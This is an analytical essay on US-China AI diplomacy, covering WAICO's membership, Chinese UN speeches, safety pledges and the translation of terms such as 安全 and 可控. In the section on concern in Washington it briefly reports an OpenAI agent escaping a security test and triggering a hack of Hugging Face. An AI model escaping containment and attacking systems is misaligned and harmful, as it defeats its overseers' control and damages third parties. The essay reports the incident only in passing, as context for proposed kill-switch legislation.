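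The State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June 2026 that they couldn't belong to both the American grouping and China's. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, which draws on a Reuters report of 14 August. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the draft named neither China nor its new organisation, and that the department had not sent it by mid-August. The draft is still good evidence that some officials see Chinese AI diplomacy as a contest for members.

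### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Arguments for this view that draw on China's own texts usually start with the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Three months earlier, Zhang Jun had told the Security Council that countries should regulate AI according to their own conditions. The Initiative made national sovereignty a principle in its own right, and Huang correctly predicted that it would become a core tenet of Chinese AI diplomacy. In July 2026, China brought a position paper built around "respecting digital sovereignty" to a UN meeting.

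Critics worry that a government could use such a principle to dismiss any foreign objection to how it uses AI on its own people. This is reasonable, given how China uses non-interference elsewhere. But the clause in the Initiative applies to those who supply AI to other countries, including Chinese suppliers as well as American ones. A small country that buys all its AI from abroad might want that protection.

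The clause against exclusive groups is also useful to China because it implicitly criticizes the G7 and the Political Declaration. Huang connects the clause to the choice of the UN as the forum for discussing a new institution, because developing countries have much more influence there than in the G7 or the OECD. Xi had already proposed an AI study group in August 2023 for BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

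Huang also argued that the timing helped China set the tone for the first AI Safety Summit, since Xi announced the Initiative two weeks before Britain opened the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Huang is probably right, and Chinese officials surely knew the summit was coming. But the Americans used the summit for publicity too, as Harris announced the first endorsers of the Political Declaration on the day it opened. China also attended the summit and signed its joint declaration, which a government interested only in promoting its own text could have refused to do.

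Premier Li Qiang presented the next major text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover cooperation on safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. In it, China describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. Wong and Fedasiuk think its proposed laboratories, safety assessments and datasets risk excluding American competitors "by design". They may be right about how China would run these programmes, but they don't cite a clause that shuts American companies out.

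### The Carnegie study

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in May 2026, covers the longer history behind these texts. Basu argues that Beijing used to seek influence mainly by exporting equipment and technical standards, and now also wants to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. Arindrajit Basu is a doctoral candidate at Leiden University and a consultant to the UN Development Programme, so his study does not represent the US government's view.

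Basu draws the lesson from the internet. In the 1990s American diplomats promoted an open, lightly regulated internet, and China had to accept those norms abroad while it built its system of censorship at home. Few countries copied that system at first. China gained influence by selling 5G networks and facial recognition equipment, often at lower prices than Western suppliers. Controls on online content later spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to authoritarian states. Basu attributes this mostly to domestic politics in those countries, not to imitation of China, but he thinks the spread gave authoritarian governments an opening to challenge the old norms.

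Basu argues that China is promoting AI norms and exporting equipment together. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia co-chair a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, which includes about eighty countries and UN bodies. China also runs training workshops and has set up cooperation centres with BRICS and Laos. Basu says the exports give China material power, and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate.

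American policy has made it easier for China to set the terms of debate. Basu points to the administration's withdrawal from bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition and to cuts in the State Department's cyber diplomacy. He writes that the diplomatic part of Trump's AI Action Plan was limited to countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and had no agenda of its own. Wong and Fedasiuk make a similar complaint from the right, and want Washington to contest the multilateral forums it has been avoiding.

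Basu's study is weakest on what Beijing believes. He writes that China increasingly thinks it can control the UN, but his evidence is that China sponsors resolutions and supports UN processes, which many governments do. He is more cautious about results, writing that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without accepting the whole Chinese view of governance. He expects them to keep dealing with several powers at once. He also wrote that they had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but within two months 28 other countries had joined China in founding one.

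### WAICO and its members

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the best evidence so far for the American view, because China has built a permanent institution headquartered in Shanghai. Li Qiang proposed it along with the Action Plan in July 2025, and the founding states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026.

WAICO had 29 founders, including China, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The full list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, also comes to 29. Some reports give 28, possibly because of an incomplete breakdown. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) has the right total, but its text names six countries and adds 10 African and 12 Asian ones, which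 makes 28 because Nicaragua is missing. Some writers may also have counted only the countries that joined China.

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to 37, and The Next Web reported 38 by mid-August.

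The 37 include no G7 country, no EU member, and none of the 36 American treaty allies counted earlier among the Political Declaration's supporters. Georgia is the only one of the 37 that had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023. On this evidence, WAICO is at least as one-sided as the American declaration. WAICO's founders, like the Declaration's, say that any state may join.

WAICO's founders include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal, so it isn't simply a club of autocracies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China's strategy as wooing the "Global South", a loose term for developing countries, and using their support to help set international norms. It counts all 29 founders as members of the Global South, though the term fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly.

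Some Washington observers see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, the American-led group that aims to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents it this way. But the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, five months after Li proposed WAICO. Pax Silica may have made WAICO more urgent for Beijing, but it can't have been the original reason for it.

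The form China chose for WAICO is harder to reconcile with its own diplomacy. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a UN meeting in September 2024 that the world had only one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core. Yet WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Basu had predicted that China would use the organisation to build agreement among its members first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. That prediction will gain support if WAICO members vote together on AI resolutions more often than they did before joining.

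WAICO's actual programme is more modest. It prioritises training people and sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's development goals. The matching platform could easily become a sales channel for Chinese firms. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), one contributor doubts that norm-setting is the right starting point for understanding the organisation. Another calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" but still thinks Europe should watch who joins. Neither the training nor the matching would limit what any member builds or deploys, so WAICO is evidence of China's ambition but reveals very little about its restraint.

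### What Chinese diplomats talk about at the UN

Arguments about Chinese intentions tend to rely on a few prominent documents, so it helps to look at more ordinary diplomatic speech. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) examines 794 documents of speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. The two researchers, at the University of Lodz in Poland, took the Chinese texts from the website of China's UN mission. They marked passages for seven themes and counted how often AI shared a passage with each of the other themes: development, society, the economy, governance, security, and "hegemony and the West".

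AI accounted for only 322 of the 8,451 marked segments. It overlapped with other themes 412 times, including 165 times with development but only seven times with the theme of hegemony and the West. Adding mentions of the United States to that theme raised the overlap to eight. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China's diplomats mostly keep AI separate from direct rivalry with the United States.

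Seven overlaps is very few, but hegemony was a rare theme, so it couldn't overlap with anything very often. The published counts allow a fairer test, which is to compare each theme's share of the AI overlaps with its share of all non-AI segments.

| Theme | Share of non-AI segments | Share of overlaps with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Society | 23.9% | 8.7% |
| Security | 23.7% | 13.1% |
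| Governance | 7.9% | 29.4% |
| Economy | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The conclusion about rivalry holds up, though the narrow category supports it only weakly. The wider category, which includes mentions of the United States, provides stronger support. It had 648 segments, or about 7.6 percent of the non-AI total, so a proportional overlap with AI would have produced about 31 shared passages instead of eight. The researchers give inconsistent totals for the narrow category (196, 232 and 415), but AI overlaps with it less than proportionally on all of them.

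Governance made up about 8 percent of the non-AI segments and 29 percent of the overlaps with AI, so Chinese diplomats were more likely to bring up rules when they talked about AI than when they talked about other subjects. That fits the American view that China wants to write the rules. But a government worried about the technology would also bring up rules, and the UN's meetings on AI are often about governance.

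Chinese diplomats can also make clear that they are criticising Washington without naming it. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI was not "a prize for a select few" and that China opposed "small circles" aimed at specific nations.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło go further, arguing that China deliberately keeps words such as "fairness" and "people-centred" vague to attract a broad coalition without accepting enforceable duties. They also find that its diplomats avoid subjects such as domestic surveillance. *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, finds the same omissions across Chinese policy documents and agreements with other governments.

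The omissions are real and convenient for Beijing. But the counts can't show that the vagueness is deliberate, and the researchers had no separate category for surveillance or enforcement. Vague language is normal in texts that need the support of nearly every government, and the Political Declaration has plenty of it, including the promise to release "appropriate information".

### China's reply

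Chinese officials and state media answer that China is giving developing countries what they asked for. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a response to "the call of the Global South" to close the gap in digital technology and AI. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by the Tsinghua centre CISS, presents WAICO as a way to strengthen those countries' representation and voice, and mentions 5,000 training places for them. Xi said at the 2024 G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI must not become "a game for rich countries and the rich".

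The American letter was easy for Chinese commentators to criticise. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, quote observers who call it a coercive, zero-sum manoeuvre. One of them, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to divide the world market. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, so it carries little official weight, but Washington makes the complaint about small circles more persuasive by telling other governments to choose between two groupings. At least one country had joined both by then.

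There is good evidence that the demand for access is real. No government blocked China's 2024 resolution, and within two months representatives of nearly 40 countries attended the first training workshop in Shanghai. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web, against 418 million in 2026 for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Downloads are a crude measure, and many must come from rich countries, but poor countries have an obvious reason to want a capable model they can run cheaply, even without Chinese propaganda.

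China's claim to speak for those countries is weaker. India, the most populous developing country, isn't among the 37 members on the July list. Basu finds that many governments in the Global South also value liberal norms and human rights safeguards, which get little attention in the Chinese programme. The figure of 5,000 training places comes from state media, and The Next Web cautions that nobody has independently confirmed it.

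### Influence and sincerity

China could want its terms to prevail, as American analysts believe, and still intend to keep its pledges. A government that wants people to stay in control of AI has good reason to persuade other governments, and it will probably want the credit too. Basu himself observes that the United States shaped internet governance both to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies, and few Americans would conclude from this that their diplomats never believed in an open internet.

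American officials are equally frank about seeking influence over AI. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the New Delhi summit in 2026. Either government would likely seek influence whether or not it was sincere, so doing so is little evidence of sincerity or insincerity.

Promoting a pledge abroad may make it a little harder to break. A country that has spent years telling dozens of others to respect sovereignty and keep AI under human control will lose some credibility if it is caught doing the opposite. But others have to be able to detect the violation, which is a serious problem when military systems are secret.

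More useful evidence comes from cases where a government would have to give something up to keep a principle. In 2021, China signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance. Following it would have required China to ban its own practices, Huang writes. China took credit for the principle without changing its conduct, which is much better evidence of insincerity than the timing of a speech or the choice of a forum. But this case concerns domestic policing, and a government might break that promise and still keep one about weapons whose failure would endanger its own forces.

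DeepSeek's models offer a current test of the sovereignty clause. Wong and Fedasiuk report that the models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, and repeat official Chinese positions on Taiwan. Some of this behavior remains when researchers remove the basic filters and run the models themselves. A Brazilian ministry that downloads such a model gets Chinese political rules that Brazil never adopted, which seems inconsistent with respecting Brazilian sovereignty. Developers may simply be training one model to satisfy regulators at home, and users can retrain it. But if Beijing cares about sovereignty as a principle and not only about influence, it could let developers release versions abroad without those restrictions.

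Another test is whether a government will support a good rule when its rival gets the credit. A state that wanted only discourse power would avoid documents other than its own. China signed the Bletchley declaration and the first REAIM call to action, both from Western hosts, but it has not joined the Political Declaration, for which Washington would get the credit.

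## The view that both governments partly mean what they say

Some researchers hold that part of what Washington and Beijing say about AI risk is sincere, and that analysts who attribute all of it to self-interest lose information. To support this view, researchers need only show that some officials and advisers worry about the technology and that this worry sometimes affects what their governments say.

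In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Someone who assumes that Chinese leaders only discuss AI to win influence has no reason to notice the new phrase or to ask why Xi started using it in 2026.

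### A list of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, has collected statements like this one in a three-page memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo's stated purpose is to compile statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". It does not explain how MIRI found the statements, and it includes no evidence to the contrary.

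Seven of the July edition's twelve entries are statements by Chinese officials or documents that the government issued or signed. The best come from very senior people. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top body, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments", and that countries should ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". MIRI also lists Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons.

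The other five entries come from experts, as does every mention of extinction or existential risk. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, appears in four of the five. The list is so dominated by a small group of scientists that it is strong evidence about them but weaker evidence about the leadership.

MIRI quotes Xi's Shanghai speech fairly but selectively. It joins two of his sentences about loss of control without changing their meaning. But it ends another quotation, on keeping AI under human control, just before Xi asks countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept". Chinese diplomats made the same complaint in the 2021 position paper, and it probably refers to American technology restrictions. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends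 the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the complaint and the line on human control but drops the sentence about loss of control. The ministry cut most of the closing passage, so the omission may be ordinary shortening. Xi put a safety concern and a grievance in the same paragraph, and readers can easily miss one of them.

A list of favourable quotations can show that some senior Chinese figures have voiced concern, but not how often they do so, how they rank that concern against other goals, or what they say on other days. Anyone could compile an equally accurate list of discouraging signals, several of them from *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a "medium-low priority",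 because it would be very severe but was unlikely soon. The same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum run by China's internet regulator, warned of risks to human survival, but the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion there.

Those signals may already be out of date. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks and that Xi had now made it prominent. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had also flagged loss-of-control risks. Lu thinks Chinese leaders take safety more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address foreigners' concerns.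 She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati was also cautious, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### Searching in both countries

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is a more even-handed collection that also covers American statements. Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese search with the usual term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They found further keywords in the results, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized government officials and senior academics who advise them. Their American search was similar and concentrated on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

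Some experts in both countries feared that AI could escape human control or rapidly improve itself in an "intelligence explosion". Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". In Washington, Mitt Romney and three other senators warned that AI might help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too serious to ignore.

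However, the American and Chinese examples come from different kinds of sources. Three of the five American examples on safety come from members of Congress. None of the seven Chinese examples comes from a political leader. Four are by scientists, and three are from rules for generative AI issued by TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee.

Wong and Fedasiuk criticise those rules for keeping politically inconvenient material out of training data, and two of Wasil and Durgin's three extracts are indeed about illegal or "unhealthy" content. In the third, the committee tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, self-replicate or modify themselves. Somebody on the committee was probably worried about self-replication, since censorship doesn't require a clause about it.

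Wasil and Durgin say that their study's method is subjective and that they looked only for public statements acknowledging extreme risks, without trying to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Such a search is unlikely to find officials who never think about existential risk.

### How Chinese experts built a safety institute

When Wasil and Durgin wrote, China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute like the ones in Britain and the United States. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie paper that draws on dozens of interviews, credits the launch to a few well-connected experts who had spent years pushing for such a body.

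A small group of Chinese scientists started worrying about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Several leading Chinese scientists signed international warnings in 2023. That November, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, which gave the Chinese experts a model to copy. By June 2024 panellists at a major Beijing conference were openly enthusiastic about a Chinese institute.

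A month later, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, gave them an opening by calling for an AI safety supervision system. The Economist read this as the clearest signal yet from Xi that he took the "doomers" seriously, and MIRI quoted that judgement in its April 2026 edition. The interpretation was generous, because according to Singer and colleagues, the official explanation of the decision referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". MIRI had dropped the Economist quotation by July, when it could quote Xi directly.

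Rival institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and the government avoided choosing between them by approving a network of existing bodies. The network's public advocate was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads CISS, the Tsinghua centre in the Track II dialogue. She announced it in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she also argued that open-source models, in which China is strong, have safety advantages over the closed systems of leading Western developers. Fu evidently cares about catastrophic risk and is comfortable with a remedy that also benefits Chinese companies.

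Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is real. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said at a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The conference was still largely domestic then, so he was not just telling foreigners what they wanted to hear. But Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the association mainly to get into international discussions.

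The association's design supports that explanation. It represents China abroad and does not test models, although some of its members do. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers later in 2025 by the same Carnegie authors, reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. By contrast, the British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name and after it in the Chinese one. The association has survived, however, and it organised a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety at the 2026 Shanghai conference.

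### Two sets of company pledges

Scott Singer, the lead author of that paper, had already found signs of agreement among companies. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only leading Chinese developer among them. In December, CAICT announced a Chinese set of commitments with seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found a "strong similarity" between the two texts. Both sets of companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), to be open about capabilities and limits, and to set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording was identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

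Singer also described a large difference. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are levels of risk that a company promises not to cross, and on what the company will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese commitments lack that focus but include more on data security and open-source models. He suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to reassure its technology industry. That explanation is plausible, but the difference still means that the two sets of companies agreed mostly on less demanding promises, such as red-teaming, which takes some money and staff time. A red line is more demanding because it can force a company to withhold a product.

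Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected that the two sides mean different things by safety. The Chinese word (安全) covers both safety and security, and Colville showed how regulators apply it. Standards released in March 2025 require developers to test each model with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions monthly. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the pledge helped draft the standards.

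Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, but within the limits of "national unity". Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever democratized.

Colville is right that political control comes first in the standards, and a Western reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese pledge should not assume that it means keeping AI from going rogue. But he doesn't show that Chinese developers ignore that danger. A model that evades questions about Uyghurs might still help someone make a pathogen, and finding out requires a separate test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran tests of that kind in 2025, using software from the British safety institute. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote on the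 internet regulator's website that a revised safety framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Regulators who see these aims as parts of one problem can be sincere about all three.

Singer's companies have a weaker record of keeping their promises. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by late 2025, and compliance among the other signatories was patchy. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a new model from Zhipu, which had signed both pledges. CAISI (2026) found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. The evaluators work for a rival government, but their findings are specific enough for others to check.

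### Concern in Washington

American statements deserve the same test. A list of promising signals from Washington in 2024 would have included Biden's executive order on AI, the new safety institute and the senators' warnings, and much of it would have been obsolete within months. Singer and colleagues recount that Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute's director resigned, and the Commerce Department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its core functions. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

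The concern came back in spring 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April an interviewer asked Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch", and he said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. By early May, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the administration was about to adopt oversight policies it had once rejected. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that the Treasury secretary had privately expressed alarm at how slowly the work was going.

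This is better evidence of sincerity than most of the official speeches, because Bessent was complaining to colleagues rather than to a foreign audience, and the administration had to embarrass itself a little to take up a worry it had mocked. But the worry was largely about hackers and misuse, and it didn't lead directly to a policy. Fortune reported that Trump called off the expected executive order on 21 May.

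By September he had changed his tone. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he called warnings about AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). It was his third attack in three days on calls for safety regulation, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). A Chinese think tank that followed MIRI's method could accurately quote his April remark and omit the ones from September.

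Congress has been steadier. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Days later the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endangered human life or the economy, according to a report on Lieu's office website. American concern survived the change of administration, but it has depended a good deal on recent incidents and on who took part in the discussions.

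### Experts and commanders

The main weakness of this view is that almost none of the people it relies on command any forces. MIRI doesn't quote a military officer. Wasil and Durgin don't either, and they leave military uses of AI to future research. Yao and Xue can influence civilian regulators, and the Chinese industry alliance behind the company pledges has made recommendations that later became law. Singer and colleagues describe no similar way for Tsinghua to influence the People's Liberation Army.

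A scientist's fear of superintelligence also has little bearing on whether an army will let a drone choose its own targets. A general could fully share that fear and still want the drone, because he considers it a much simpler machine that his own side controls.

Xi is the obvious exception, since he chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces. But he didn't mention weapons in his Shanghai speech, and outsiders know very little about how he sees the technology. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar who has argued that Beijing is taking AI safety more seriously, said "we don't really know" when the China Media Project asked him what China's leaders understand about AI. The government listens to Yao, and Xi once sent him a letter of congratulation, but that doesn't show what Xi concluded from Yao's warnings.

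American intentions are easier to observe, and they show that officials can worry about AI without slowing its military use. In May 2026 senior officials in Washington were alarmed by what Mythos could do, but in June Trump signed the memorandum that ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

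## Words that change meaning between English and Chinese

Colville's complaint about the Chinese company pledges was partly about translation. American and Chinese experts were worried about such misunderstandings, so they wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms, which the Brookings Institution and CISS first published in August 2024. The glossaries help show how much of the distrust comes from language. This section starts with four terms that recur in restraint statements.

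### 安全: safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to pick one. Safety concerns harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Britain's AI Safety Institute had just renamed itself the AI Security Institute, and the Center worried that the new name reflected a narrower focus. If 安全 is used for both "safety" and "security", the old and new names are identical in Chinese.

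Neighbouring words usually tell Chinese readers whether 安全 (ānquán) means safety or security, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). But 人工智能安全 ("AI ānquán") has no settled meaning, and translators have handled it inconsistently. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper on the subject uses "security", even in a passage that runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English speakers would call those safety topics. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* calls for defusing "AI safety risks" and for putting "equal emphasis on development and security", where the Chinese has 安全 both times. The switch is reasonable because the second phrase is a stock slogan about state security, but someone reading only the English would think TC260 had changed the subject.

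The Chinese word *ānquán* covers both "safety" and "security", so either translation can mislead. An American who sees "AI security" in a Chinese document may assume that it concerns threats to the Communist Party and skip a passage on runaway models, while one who sees "AI safety" may overlook the censorship rules. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistics chapter that paraphrases the English, German and Chinese words in simple terms, reports bigger differences in meaning than most people would expect. Using one word for both doesn't prevent Chinese officials from distinguishing a faulty machine from a hostile one. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to the policy rather than the wording when it calls parts of the Chinese approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

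### 可控: controllable

可控 (kěkòng) literally means "can be controlled" but doesn't specify who is in control. The controller could be a weapon's operator, a company, a regulator, or a country that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers. The last sense is common in Chinese technology policy, where 自主可控 means roughly "independent and controllable". American officials who have spent years on trade disputes are likely to hear 可控 as a demand to buy Chinese equipment or submit to Chinese regulators.

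Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts' half of the glossary project, gives controllability a more ordinary meaning, treating it as another name for human control. People should be able to supervise a system, intervene in what it does, and suspend or terminate it. The definition even uses the Pentagon's preferred phrase, calling for "human judgment" at every stage from research to use.

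The American experts in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) define controllability differently, as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers, so a system could meet the Chinese definition because its operators can switch it off, but still fail to meet the American one.

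The Pentagon calls a system "governable" if it has a working off switch. A Chinese diplomat who wants Washington to keep its weapons 可控 ("controllable") might therefore do better to ask for "governable" ones. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also required "controllable" systems, but presumably no one took the word to include adherence to socialist values, as 可控 may in Chinese.

### 人类控制: human control

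The usual Chinese phrase for human control is 人类控制, literally "humankind control", so a promise to keep AI under 人类控制 suggests that people in general will stay in charge of it. In American debates about weapons, "human control" usually means a particular operator or commander's control over a particular use of force. An American could therefore read a general sentence about humanity, such as the one in Xi's 2023 Initiative, as a promise about who approves a strike.

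Xi used another expression at the White House in September 2026. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, he spoke of maintaining humanity's 管控 (guǎnkòng) of AI technology. The word joins "manage" and "control", and Chinese diplomats also use it for keeping disputes from getting out of hand. When Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, discussed the visit on Chinese state radio, he wanted the two countries to 管控 both their differences and the pace and direction of AI development. As he used it, the word is closer in meaning to regulating an industry than to controlling a weapon. Xi's phrase can fairly be translated as either "human control" or "human oversight".

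### 负责任: responsible

负责任 (fù zérèn) literally means "to bear responsibility". In the title of the Political Declaration, "responsible" mostly describes careful management of weapons, such as testing them. Chinese diplomacy often ties the word to a country's rank, as in 负责任大国, a "responsible great power". Diao made the same link when he said that the United States and China, as major AI countries, had both the ability and the responsibility to manage the technology's development.

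An American may find a statement like Diao's empty or suspect that it is mainly a claim to equal status. A Chinese reader may take the American usage as a judgment about which countries are respectable. Washington made that interpretation easy in 2023 when it advertised a "contrast" with China.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, saw the same problem in earlier discussions of cyberspace. At a January 2025 event, he said governments had spent a great deal of time discussing responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, but found it hard to verify and so began accusing each other of being irresponsible (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Lu preferred to discuss the safety of AI systems, which he considered more technical and more promising because nobody wants to lose control of them.

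### How the glossaries came about

Brookings dates the first round of the dialogue to October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start it on the American side, recalled at the January 2025 event that the teams exchanged memos before the early rounds. He thought the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and won't take precautions, he explained, each has a reason to cut corners too. The memos made it harder for people in either country to argue that their counterparts were ignorant.

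Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American delegation, said the teams soon found that the lack of agreed definitions was holding them back. Xiao Qian of CISS said a glossary of nuclear terms encouraged the Chinese team. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. She thought that if those governments could agree on nuclear terms, Chinese and American scholars could try to do the same for AI.

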